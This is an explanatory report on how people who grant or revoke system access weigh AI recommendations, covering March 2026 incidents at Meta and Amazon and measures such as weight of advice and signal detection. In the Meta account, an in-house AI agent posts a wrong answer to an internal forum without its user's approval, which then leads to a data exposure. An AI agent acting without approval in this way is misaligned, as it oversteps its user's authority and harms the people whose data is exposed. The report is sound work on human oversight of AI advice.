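# How people weigh confident AI advice in decisions about system access

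## Access decisions made with AI advice

An access decision determines which people and programs may read, change or run something on a computer system. Operators, the people who make or approve these decisions, include identity administrators, security analysts, managers who sign off on their team's permissions, and programmers who let an AI agent work on their machines. An AI agent is software built on a language model that can take steps such as running commands or posting messages, as well as produce text. Many operators now see an AI system's recommendation before they decide. If they follow a wrong recommendation or ignore a right one, they may expose private data or lock colleagues out of their work. Psychologists have studied how people use advice for decades, though mostly on tasks very different from computer security.

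### Two incidents in March 2026

In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyze it. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which broke the story. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* reports that the answer was wrong, but the employee who had asked the question followed it, and the change opened systems to engineers who had no permission to see them. Sensitive company and user data stayed visible to unauthorized staff for almost two hours, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Meta rated the event SEV1, the second-highest level on its severity scale.

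The agent published a text that its user had not approved, but it changed no permissions. A person made the change that exposed the data. Many retellings conflate these actions. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, presents the agent as the cause in its title and omits the employee who acted. In Knowles (2026), *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, a security executive describes an engineer who asked an agent for help and got a plan that exposed the data. The executive's account doesn't mention a forum or a second employee.

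A rule that agents may not post without approval would have addressed the first failure, but the engineer could still have read the answer, found it plausible and posted it, giving the same colleague the same wrong advice. Tighter limits on the agent's own permissions would not obviously have helped either. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, said in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent "didn't need privileged access to cause a breach", only a person who trusted its output.

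Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton similarly told The Verge that the agent took no technical action beyond posting bad advice, which a human could also have done. Clayton said the employee knew the answer came from a bot, citing a disclaimer in the footer and the employee's own reply on the thread, and added that other checks by the engineer who acted would have prevented the incident. The Verge objected that a human might have tested the answer further before sharing it. Meta has an obvious interest in shifting attention from its software to its staff, but its account of how the incident happened seems right. That account is also awkward for the company, because the employee had seen the warning label and still followed the advice.

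According to Engadget, Meta's internal report also listed other, unspecified problems that contributed to the breach, so it is less certain how far the advice alone was to blame. The Verge does not quote the agent's post, so its account does not show whether the answer persuaded the employee because it sounded confident, looked technically plausible, or was the first reply.

Amazon described a similar sequence of events in the same month, but this one involved an outage in its retail store, and no one gained access they should not have had. Amazon said in a public statement that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". An engineer who opened the wiki page might have noticed that it was old, but an answer drawn from the page may not show its age.

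Press reports and Amazon disagree about how much AI contributed to the company's incidents that season. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays Financial Times reporting that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and that someone deleted the phrase before the meeting about it. Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It says the cause of that one incident was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than they should have. The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a cause. Amazon's own account is enough to establish that an engineer acted on wrong advice from an AI tool.

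### What operators decide

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines access as the ability to make use of information stored in a computer system. To authorize is to grant a person or program that ability, and to revoke is to take it away. The paper also uses the term "prescript", now rare, for a rule that people must follow before access begins, which creates "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access". People receive advice from an AI system at this point, when they are judging whether access is needed.

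Granting a role is the most familiar kind of access decision. A role is a bundle of permissions, such as those of a database administrator, and somebody has to decide who gets it and, later, who keeps it. Microsoft's Entra service, which manages sign-ins and permissions for companies, lets them schedule periodic reviews of group memberships, application assignments and privileged roles. Microsoft said that reviewers often rubber-stamp these because they face long lists of names with little context, but it said so while announcing an AI product meant to help them.

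Microsoft's Access Review Agent recommended "approve" or "deny" for each person and gave a short written justification. Microsoft explains that a fixed scoring rule produced the recommendation from signals such as whether the person had signed in and whether their employment had ended. A language model then wrote the justification. Because the justification was written separately, its fluency did not indicate how strong the score was. After customer feedback, Microsoft decided not to release the agent generally and set 27 March 2026 as the date for withdrawing the preview.

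A conditional access policy is a rule about sign-ins, such as one that requires a second proof of identity from anyone outside the office. Microsoft's *Review suggestions from the Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2026) covers another AI agent, which suggests changes to these policies for an administrator to review and apply. One click can change access for as many people as a thousand individual grants would, so a mistake can do much more damage than one bad grant.

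Closing a security alert is often an access decision, though a less obvious one. Suppose monitoring software flags a sign-in from a country where the employee has never been. An analyst who closes the alert as harmless leaves the account working. That is correct if the employee is on holiday, but if a thief has the password, it lets the thief keep using the account.

The newest kind of decision comes up when an AI agent is about to take an action itself. Programmers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can require their approval before it takes certain actions, as Nolan (2026) explains in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*. A permission prompt then appears on the screen. The programmer allows or denies that one action, and the agent carries on or stops.

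### Least privilege and the price of each error

The usual standard for a correct access decision is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder stated it as a design principle that every program and every user should work "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that it limits the damage from an accident or error, so the rule does not assume that anyone is malicious.

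The principle of least privilege is hard to apply because an operator must know what the task needs and what else the access makes possible. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the second difficulty with an imaginary user, O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could ever read a certain file, one must check whether O'Hara may read it now, whether O'Hara may change the list of people who can read it, whether O'Hara may change who can change that list, and so on. An operator looking at one line of a review does not see these indirect routes to access, and a recommendation attached to that line may not show them either.

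An earlier outage at Amazon's cloud business shows why least privilege matters. In December 2025 engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool, make changes that led to the outage, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Nolan. Amazon denies that AI was the cause and blames a misconfigured role, a mistake that "could occur with any developer tool". The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a tool can do only what its role permits. Whoever set the role had already determined how much damage a later mistake could do, whether a person or software made it. Amazon afterwards required a second person's review for access to live systems.

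Allowing too much access and allowing too little seldom do equal harm. Someone who wrongly loses access usually finds out within the day and complains, while someone who wrongly gains it may never notice and has no reason to complain. Saltzer and Schroeder made this argument about software, where a faulty mechanism that refuses permission fails safely because users soon detect it, but one that wrongly allows access produces a failure that "may go unnoticed in normal use". They concluded that the default should be no access. Their reasoning applies fairly well to human decisions. Revoking a permission also does not bring back data that someone has already copied.

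Still, wrongly refusing access can do more harm than wrongly granting it. An engineer locked out during an outage cannot repair it, while many excess permissions sit unused for years and harm nobody. In an Entra access review, a reviewer who is unsure can choose "Don't know", and according to Microsoft's instructions, the user then keeps their access. This protects people's work when a reviewer hesitates, but it is the reverse of the default that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted. If confident AI advice led that reviewer to choose "approve" instead, the user's access would be unchanged, but the record would show that somebody had checked it.

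### A proposed action as advice

A permission prompt shows the user a command to approve or reject, such as one that deletes a folder or copies a file to a server. Even if the prompt doesn't state a recommendation, the user can reasonably take the command as advice to run it now, because the agent's model produced it as the next step toward the user's goal.

A prompt to approve a command differs from an argued recommendation in ways that could affect how people respond. A reviewer who reads "deny, because this person left the team in May" can check the reason. A bare command comes with no reason, alternative or degree of confidence, and the user has to work out what it would do, usually without having thought of another command to compare it with. Refusing also interrupts a job the user asked for, which favours approval. Approval starts the action at once, whereas the Meta employee still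 had to carry out the change and could have reconsidered first. Findings about written advice may therefore not fully apply to prompts. An approval rate, the share of prompts that users accept, is also hard to interpret by itself, because most of the proposed commands may have been fine.

Users can also give their approval in advance. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, let Claude Code make and execute changes to a website from start to finish. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation treated the live site as safe to delete and erased a database holding years of course data. Nolan reports that Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff, and later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion. A prompt before the deletion would have let Grigorev stop it, but only if he had recognized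 the command as wrong.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Recognizing wrong advice is something that researchers can test directly. Their standard tool is the judge-advisor experiment, which has two roles. The judge makes the decision and alone has the final say. The advisor, a person or a machine, supplies an opinion. The procedure runs in three steps:

1. The judge answers a question unaided.
2. The judge receives the advisor's answer, sometimes with reasons or a statement of confidence.
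3. The judge gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first.

Suppose the question is whether a contractor should keep access to a payroll database. The judge first answers "remove it", the advisor answers "keep it", and the judge's final answer is "keep it". The advice has probably changed the judge's mind. Without the first answer, researchers couldn't tell this judge from one who had favored "keep it" all along. They have several formulas for how far an answer moves, and all of them compare the answers before and after the advice. Experimenters can also hold the advice constant and vary only its wording. If more judges switch when the same wrong answer is given in a more confident tone, the tone is responsible.

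People making access decisions rarely commit to an answer before they see advice. The Meta employee had a question and, as far as the reports show, no answer of their own. Few programmers write down the command they would have chosen before a permission prompt appears. An experiment that requires a first answer may therefore make people more resistant to advice than they would be at work, or at least more aware that they disagree with it.

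The experimenter also knows which answers are correct, so they can sort each response to advice into one of four outcomes. Accepting wrong advice is called over-acceptance, and rejecting right advice is called under-acceptance. The other two outcomes, accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, are desirable. The effect of each outcome on a computer system depends on whether the advice was to allow or refuse access.

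| Outcome | The advice was to allow | The advice was to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice, accepted | A person gets access they need | Access that nobody needs comes to an end |
| Correct advice, rejected (under-acceptance) | A person who needs access goes without | A person keeps access they should have lost |
| Incorrect advice, accepted (over-acceptance) | A person gets access they should not have | A person loses access that their job requires |
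| Incorrect advice, rejected | Unneeded access never begins | A person keeps access they need |

Over-acceptance is thus different from lax security, since an operator who ignores a correct warning to remove someone's access leaves the same kind of hole as one who follows a wrong suggestion to grant it. No fixed attitude avoids both errors. Accepting all advice prevents under-acceptance but lets every piece of wrong advice through, and rejecting all advice does the opposite.

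Incidents like those at Meta and Amazon come almost entirely from one row of the table, because reporters hear about wrong advice when someone follows it and it causes visible trouble. They do not hear about the engineer who thought a similar answer looked odd and checked it, and they seldom hear about good advice that an operator rejected. The two cases show that competent staff at large technology companies sometimes act on wrong AI advice, but how often this happens is unknown because nobody has counted the times the advice was right or someone caught the mistake.

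## How to measure good and bad use of advice

Researchers who study advice measure how much people change their answers after receiving it, and whether the new answers are better. The simplest measures cover only the size of the change.

### How far an answer moves

When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice. It divides the distance a person moved by the distance they would have moved if they had adopted the advice completely:

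weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose an operator would grant a contractor 8 hours of administrator access, an AI system recommends 24, and the operator settles on 16. The operator moved 8 of the 16 hours between the first choice and the advice, so the weight is 0.5. Staying at 8 hours would have given a weight of 0, and going to 24 a weight of 1. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first choice. It falls below 0 when people move away from the advice and rises above 1 when they overshoot it.

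Many access decisions have only two options, such as whether an account keeps or loses a role. For these, researchers use the switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the advisor's answer. If an operator and an AI system initially disagree about 50 accounts and the operator switches to the AI's answer on 15, the switch rate is 30%.

Neither measure shows whether people were right to follow the advice as much as they did. If the contractor's job needed 24 hours, the operator who chose 16 moved too little, and if it needed 8, the operator should not have moved at all. The weight is 0.5 in both cases. Similarly, a switch rate of 30% would be good if the AI was right about exactly those 15 accounts, and bad if it was wrong about all of them.

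Advice from a language model is also harder to score than a number or a yes-or-no answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025) that such advice can be partly right, that people can adopt one part and reject another, and that a long conversation may have no single moment when the advice arrives. For example, an administrator who accepts one of three suggested changes to a sign-in policy can't be scored simply as having switched or stayed. Permission prompts are easier to score because each asks for a yes or a no.

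### Separating right advice from wrong advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that account for whether the advice is right. Relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong answers that people correct after right advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of initially right answers that people keep after wrong advice. A perfect user of advice would score 100% on both. For yes-or-no questions, relative AI reliance equals the switch rate for right advice, and relative self-reliance equals 100% minus the switch rate for wrong advice.

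Both measures depend on the judge's first answer. Schemmer and colleagues give an ethical reason for recording it, which is that it matters whether the AI led someone to abandon a correct answer or whether that person would have made the mistake anyway.

The researchers tried the measures on 199 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave an answer, saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change their answer. The researchers picked the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. One group saw only the verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it.

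Without highlights, participants corrected 30% of their wrong answers when the advice was right and kept 72% of their right answers when it was wrong. With highlights, they corrected 39% and kept 69%. The rise in corrections was of borderline statistical significance, and the fall in right answers kept could easily have been due to chance.

Participants in Schemmer and colleagues' study switched to the AI's answer about as often when it was wrong (28% of the time) as when it was right (30%). This suggests that they couldn't recognize wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% of right answers they kept when the advice was wrong as evidence that they could. That percentage is their relative self-reliance, and someone who rarely changes their answer will score well on it without any ability to judge advice. Relative self-reliance and the rate of switching to right advice therefore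 mean little without each other.

This literature also has several names for the same outcome. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, lists three terms for when someone starts with a wrong answer, receives correct advice and keeps the wrong answer: "under-reliance", "incorrect self-reliance" and "detrimental self-reliance". The review found only limited research on whether the competing measures are valid across different kinds of task.

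### Discrimination and response bias

Signal detection theory can be used to combine the two switch rates. Psychologists use it to study how people tell two kinds of thing apart when the evidence is unclear, such as a faint sound and silence. Here the two kinds are correct and incorrect recommendations. Correct ones look more convincing to the operator on average, but some incorrect ones look good and some correct ones look odd. The operator accepts any recommendation that looks more convincing than some cutoff.

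Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two groups in the operator's eyes. Response bias, written c, describes where the operator puts the cutoff. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, is a standard guide to the calculations. For advice, the formulas are:

d′ = z(acceptance rate for correct advice) − z(acceptance rate for incorrect advice)

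c = −½ × [z(acceptance rate for correct advice) + z(acceptance rate for incorrect advice)]

The z in these formulas converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that percentage of the curve below it. For example, z is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84%, about 1.64 for 95%, and about −1 for 16%. The conversion stretches the scale near its ends, so going from 94% to 99% changes z much more than going from 50% to 55%.

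A d′ of 0 means the person accepts wrong advice as readily as right advice. *FAQ/sigdet*, a page on the CBU statistics Wiki from a research unit in Cambridge, gives d′ values up to 2 as typical. A negative c means the person leans toward accepting advice, and a positive c means they lean toward rejecting it.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argued for using signal detection theory to study people who supervise AI. They treat the error as the signal to detect, so response bias is a tendency to report errors, and the signs are reversed. They also apply the theory to unfair outputs, not only inaccurate ones, and note that researchers must then choose a standard of fairness before counting mistakes. Access decisions raise a similar difficulty. A recommendation to let an engineer keep a rarely used permission may violate a strict reading of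 least privilege but still be right for a team that needs the engineer on call.

Spotting errors is also not enough to prevent them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which depends partly on what the supervisor can do after noticing a problem. An analyst who recognizes every bad recommendation but has no authority to override it would have a high d′ without preventing any harm.

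In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied the formulas to ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The participants, who included dermatologists, endoscopists and online workers, judged things such as skin lesions, news headlines and faked videos. None of the tasks involved access decisions. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which indicate weak discrimination and a lean toward rejecting advice. For some datasets, Berger and colleagues had to estimate switching by comparing people who saw advice with others who did not, so the rates are not based entirely on observed switches.

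Their d′ covers only cases where a person's first answer disagreed with the AI's. At work, operators usually don't record a first answer, so we can only count how often they accept correct and incorrect recommendations overall. A d′ based on all recommendations partly reflects how well operators know the job. An operator who never read the AI's advice but was right 70% of the time alone would agree with 70% of correct recommendations and 30% of incorrect ones, for a d′ of about 1.05. This overall d′ is suitable for studying how many bad recommendations get through a review, but testing whether people can judge advice that contradicts them requires using only the disagreements.

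### A worked example with three designs

In this invented example, a company tests three versions of an access review screen. Each version shows operators 200 AI recommendations, 160 correct and 40 incorrect. Design A is the existing screen. Design B adds a warning that the AI can make mistakes. Design C shows the record behind each recommendation, such as when someone last used the account.

| | Design A | Design B | Design C |
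|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 152 of 160 (95%) | 136 of 160 (85%) | 152 of 160 (95%) |
| Incorrect advice accepted | 32 of 40 (80%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1.90 |
| Response bias (c) | −1.24 | −0.64 | −0.70 |
| Handled correctly, of 200 | 160 | 152 | 176 |

With Design B, operators accept 24 wrong recommendations instead of 32, but they also reject 24 right ones instead of 8 and handle fewer cases correctly overall, because the warning made them more suspicious of every recommendation. Design B would still look like a success if the company measured only over-acceptance. Design C reduces over-acceptance further without losing any correct acceptances.

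Under the bell-curve model, extra caution alone would explain why the gap between the two acceptance rates is wider in B (25 percentage points) than in A (15), so the wider gap is not evidence that B improves discrimination. Suppose A's operators became stricter, but no better at judging advice, until they accepted 85% of correct recommendations, as B's operators do. The model predicts that they would then accept about 59% of incorrect ones, and B's operators accept 60%. This reasoning assumes, as Berger and colleagues also do, that correct and incorrect recommendations form bell curves of equal width.

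The overall acceptance rate can also mislead. Design B has the lowest score of the three, but a manager who sees only that its operators accept 80% of the advice from an AI that is right 80% of the time might think they trust it the right amount. Of the 160 recommendations they accept, 136 are correct and 24 are incorrect. Design A's operators handle 160 cases correctly, the same number as software that accepts every recommendation.

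*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of cases that participants handled appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, and the study found no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. When most advice is right, people can raise the share of cases they handle appropriately just by accepting more advice.

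### When the errors have different costs

Counting the cases handled correctly treats every mistake as equally bad, which is seldom true of access decisions. Compared with Design A, Design B leads people to accept 8 fewer wrong recommendations but reject 16 more right ones. Design B is therefore the better choice if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than twice as harmful as rejecting a right one.

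Suppose all 200 recommendations are to grant access to payroll data, and a wrong grant does five times as much harm as a wrong refusal. If a wrong refusal counts as 1 point and a wrong grant as 5, the mistakes total 168 points under A, 144 under B and 88 under C. B's warning is now worth having, although it didn't help anyone judge advice better. The harms could be quite different for recommendations to remove access, so a company should do this calculation separately for the two kinds of advice.

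Signal detection theory also gives the best cutoff for accepting a recommendation, which depends on how common errors are and what each outcome is worth. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people's skill at working with AI, includes the general formula. In the payroll example, the formula implies that an operator should accept a recommendation only if it is more than five-sixths (about 83%) likely to be right. The AI is right 80% of the time, so an operator who knows nothing else about a recommendation should reject it.

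Operators with A's level of discrimination would do best under those costs by accepting about 55% of the correct recommendations and 25% of the incorrect ones, at a total cost of about 122. That total is lower than B's but much higher than C's, and they would refuse access to nearly half the people who need it. If both errors cost the same, the best cutoff for A's operators would raise their score only from 160 to 161. Changing how readily people accept advice can help when one error costs much more than the other, but it can't replace the ability to tell good advice from bad.

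### How much people ought to accept

For numerical answers, Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, worked out what the weight of advice should be. Their model assumes that the judge and the advisor make independent errors that scatter evenly around the true value. The best weight then depends on each one's error variance, the average squared distance from the truth:

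best weight of advice = judge's error variance ÷ (judge's error variance + advisor's error variance)

If the judge and the advisor are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5. If the judge's variance is three times the advisor's, the best weight is 0.75, so the operator who began at 8 hours should move to 20 after the advisor suggests 24. Even a much more accurate advisor should not get a weight of 1, because the judge's answer still contains some independent information.

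People seldom know these variances. Bednarik and Schultze considered a judge who overrates their own relative ability by a factor of three. If judge and advisor are equally good, weighting by that belief reduces the judge's error variance by about 38%, while a plain average reduces it by 50%. Averaging is therefore safer when someone can't tell who is better. The assumption of independence is also doubtful in access work. If an operator and an AI system both rely on the same outdated page, as could easily have happened in Amazon's incident with the old wiki, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

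People can combine yes-or-no advice with their own evidence, although they can't average the two. For example, an analyst might lock an account on weaker signs of theft if an AI system has flagged it, and require stronger signs if the system has not. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that people do adjust how much evidence they require in this way, but by less than they should.

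Whether an operator can improve on an AI's advice depends on the kind of mistakes the AI makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which follow no pattern a person could notice, from systematic ones. If all errors are random, the best policy is to always follow either the operator or the AI, whichever is more accurate on average. An operator can do better only if some errors are recognizable, for instance because the AI misjudges everyone who has recently changed teams.

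Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the common practice of counting every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. An operator who accepts advice that was 95% likely to be right has decided sensibly, even if it turns out to be wrong. They instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the one with the better expected outcome.

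One way to find out why real people fall short of the ideal decision-maker is to suppose that the ideal decision-maker must accept the AI's answer exactly as often as the people did, but can choose in which cases. The resulting drop in the ideal decision-maker's performance is "reliance loss", the harm from accepting too often or too seldom. The rest of the people's shortfall is "discrimination loss", the harm from accepting in the wrong cases.

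Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on law school admission questions. Bansal and colleagues had suspected over-reliance, and participants did accept the AI's answers more often than the ideal decision-maker would have. But nearly all of their shortfall against the ideal came from misjudging which answers to accept, not from accepting too many, so a general warning to trust the AI less would hardly have helped. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from seeing the participants' answers as well as the AI's.

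The size of the discrimination loss is uncertain because the ideal decision-maker is hard to estimate when every case is unique, as access requests often are. The main calculation assumes the ideal decision-maker knew how each case turned out, so part of the loss may be mistakes nobody could have caught. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions.

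### Why trust questionnaires are not enough

Trusting an AI system is different from accepting its advice. People can follow advice from a source they distrust because they have nothing better, or reject one suggestion from a source they generally trust. Testing operators with advice that is sometimes wrong measures what they do with it, though this takes more work than asking how much they trust the system.

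In the hotel review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without highlights and 4.40 with them. However, the share of wrong answers that people corrected was nine percentage points higher with highlights. Someone who looked only at the trust questionnaire would have concluded that the highlights had no effect.

Questionnaires provide some information about how people use advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who said they relied on the AI more also agreed with its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. Even a perfect correlation would not have shown whether people agreed with the right advice. People who made more use of the underlying evidence also reported relying on the AI less, so a company that tried to raise its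 operators' trust scores could discourage those who check the evidence.

### Too few wrong recommendations

All of these measures need a reasonable number of wrong recommendations, and a good AI system makes few. Suppose an operator accepts 95% of correct advice but has seen only five incorrect recommendations and accepted four of them. Their d′ is 0.80, the same as in Design A. If they had rejected one more, it would have been 1.39. If they had accepted all five, d′ could not have been calculated, because z for 100% is infinite. A common fix, also used by the CBU statistics Wiki, is to replace the count of zero rejections with 0.5, which gives a d′ of 0.31. A single decision can therefore greatly change how skilled the same person appears.

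Forty wrong recommendations are better but still not many. If the figures for Design A came from 200 independent decisions, the 95% confidence interval for its d′ would run from roughly 0.25 to 1.35. That interval is narrow enough to tell A from C but too wide to establish that A and B are equally good. B's warning could have helped or hurt discrimination without the test detecting it. Pooling decisions from many operators narrows the interval for a design but provides little information about any one operator, so these measures are better for comparing screens than for evaluating employees.

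If an AI system is wrong 2% of the time, a company would have to record about 2,000 ordinary recommendations to collect 40 wrong ones, and would need a way to identify them. Researchers usually get around this by showing people more mistakes than they would normally see. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, made half of the advice wrong. This gives steadier estimates, but operators who see an error in half of their cases may become much more suspicious than those who see one a month.

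## How much weight people give advice, and the effect of expertise

In most judge-advisor experiments, people end up closer to their own first answer than to the advice, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. Nearly all the evidence for it comes from people estimating numbers, and few access decisions involve that. It therefore may not conflict with cases like the one at Meta, where an employee followed an AI agent's advice.

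### The preference for one's own answer

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, asked students to estimate the dates of historical events, such as the discovery of the Dead Sea Scrolls, then showed them someone else's estimate and let them revise their own. The students gave the advice less weight than their own opinion. Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), in *Advice taking and decision-making*, reviewed earlier studies and found that people typically moved only 20% to 30% of the way toward the advice.

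Bailey and colleagues (2023) ran a meta-analysis of such experiments, using 346 average weights of advice from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The overall weight was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42), below the 0.5 that suits an equally accurate advisor. The true average may be lower, because the pattern of results suggested that some studies with low weights were not published. Age, gender and culture made no detectable difference. The analysis covered only numerical estimates, so it does not give a switch rate for yes-or-no decisions.

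People take advice for several reasons. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, trained participants to different levels on a judgment task and then offered them advice. Even experienced participants took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. All participants took more advice from advisors with more experience than their own, which suggests they were also trying to be accurate. Experienced participants took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which Harvey and Fischer interpreted as sharing responsibility for a possible mistake. An operator approving a risky permission could have the same motive, since they could point to a recorded recommendation if the approval caused problems.

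It is less clear why people don't take more advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger propose that people know the reasons for their own answer but can't see the advisor's. If so, people would discount an AI system's advice less when it gives reasons, even bad ones. Another explanation is anchoring, in which people's first answer pulls their final answer toward it. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes both explanations and notes that they could operate together. A third explanation is that people think they are better judges than others.

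Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, compared the first and third explanations and found that neither adequately accounted for the results. Their participants tended to average two other people's estimates but often ignored advice when revising their own, although they had received the same feedback about accuracy for both tasks. Discounting advice may also be a sensible habit that costs people money in the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that participants carry over caution from everyday life, where trusting too much can have very bad results.

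Discounting can disappear outside the laboratory. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, analyzed a Norwegian game show in which 49 contestants made estimates such as how far a cow walks in a day, for prizes of up to about $10,000. Contestants could get advice from friends and family, celebrities, or the average viewer in their hometown, and their mean weight of advice was 0.58. In the final round, they did not give advice more weight when more money was at stake, so money alone may not explain the result. Contestants also faced their advisors on television, where ignoring them could look rude. The advice barely improved their accuracy, because they and their advisors erred in the same direction in 117 of 147 cases.

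### What an average weight can hide

An average weight of 0.4 could mean that everyone moves 40% of the way toward the advice, or that 40% of people adopt it completely and the rest ignore it. In an invented example, 100 operators would each give a contractor 8 hours of administrator access, and an AI system recommends 24. The mean weight is 0.4 if all 100 settle on 14.4 hours, and also if 40 switch to 24 hours and 60 stay at 8.

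| | Stay at 8 hours | Move partway | Adopt 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 100 (to 14.4 hours) | 0 |
| Group 2 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Group 3 | 30 | 60 (to 16 hours) | 10 |

If the contractor needs 8 hours of access, operators in both groups grant an average of 6.4 hours too many. Everyone in Group 1 grants 14.4 hours, while 40 operators in Group 2 grant 24. A company that knew only the average could not tell whether its operators had made many small errors or fewer large ones.

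People's responses to advice usually cluster around ignoring it, adopting it fully and moving about halfway towards it. In the laboratory studies that Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite, people completely rejected advice 25% to 60% of the time and fully adopted it 2% to 13% of the time. On the game show, contestants rejected it 12% of the time and adopted it 22% of the time.

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, proposed a two-stage model. A person first chooses whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. Only those who compromise then decide how far to move toward the advice. The model can therefore show whether something like an expert label makes more people adopt the advice or makes compromisers move further. A mean weight combines these two effects.

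In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied this approach to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. People most often compromised by moving partway toward a numerical recommendation, and full adoption was relatively rare. The results varied greatly between studies and between people, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. The overall pattern may therefore be a poor guide to any one operator or task.

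### Advice from people and from algorithms

Researchers long assumed that people distrust advice from algorithms, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) traces the idea to the 1950s, when clinical psychologists rejected evidence that simple formulas predicted better than they did. Later experiments gave some support to the idea. People preferred recommendations for books, films and jokes from friends to those from software, and people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation for an operation more often than a computer's.

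The best-known evidence is a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people became less willing to choose an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative. Logg and colleagues point out that participants who had not seen the algorithm's performance either preferred it to human judgment or were indifferent, although other researchers often cite the paper as proof of a general aversion to algorithms.

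Logg and colleagues ran six experiments. In several of them, participants received identical numbers labeled as coming from either an algorithm or other people. Participants gave more weight to the numbers with the algorithm label.

| Task | Participants | Weight, human label | Weight, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predict a song's place in the charts | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
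| Predict one person's attraction to another | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guess a person's weight (repeated with students) | 154 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

In the last experiment, a third group chose their advisor, and 75% picked the algorithm over another participant. In a fifth experiment, 403 people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus on a question about air travel. The algorithm was chosen by 88% of people when the alternative was another participant, and by 66% when it was their own estimate. They chose before making any estimates themselves. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to favor the human advice. The sixth experiment compared members of the public with national security professionals.

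When Himmelstein and Budescu reanalyzed these data with their two-stage model, they found that the preference for algorithms arose in the first stage. The label affected whether people declined or adopted the advice, but not how far people who compromised moved toward it. This matters for access decisions because most of them allow only a choice between adopting and declining the advice.

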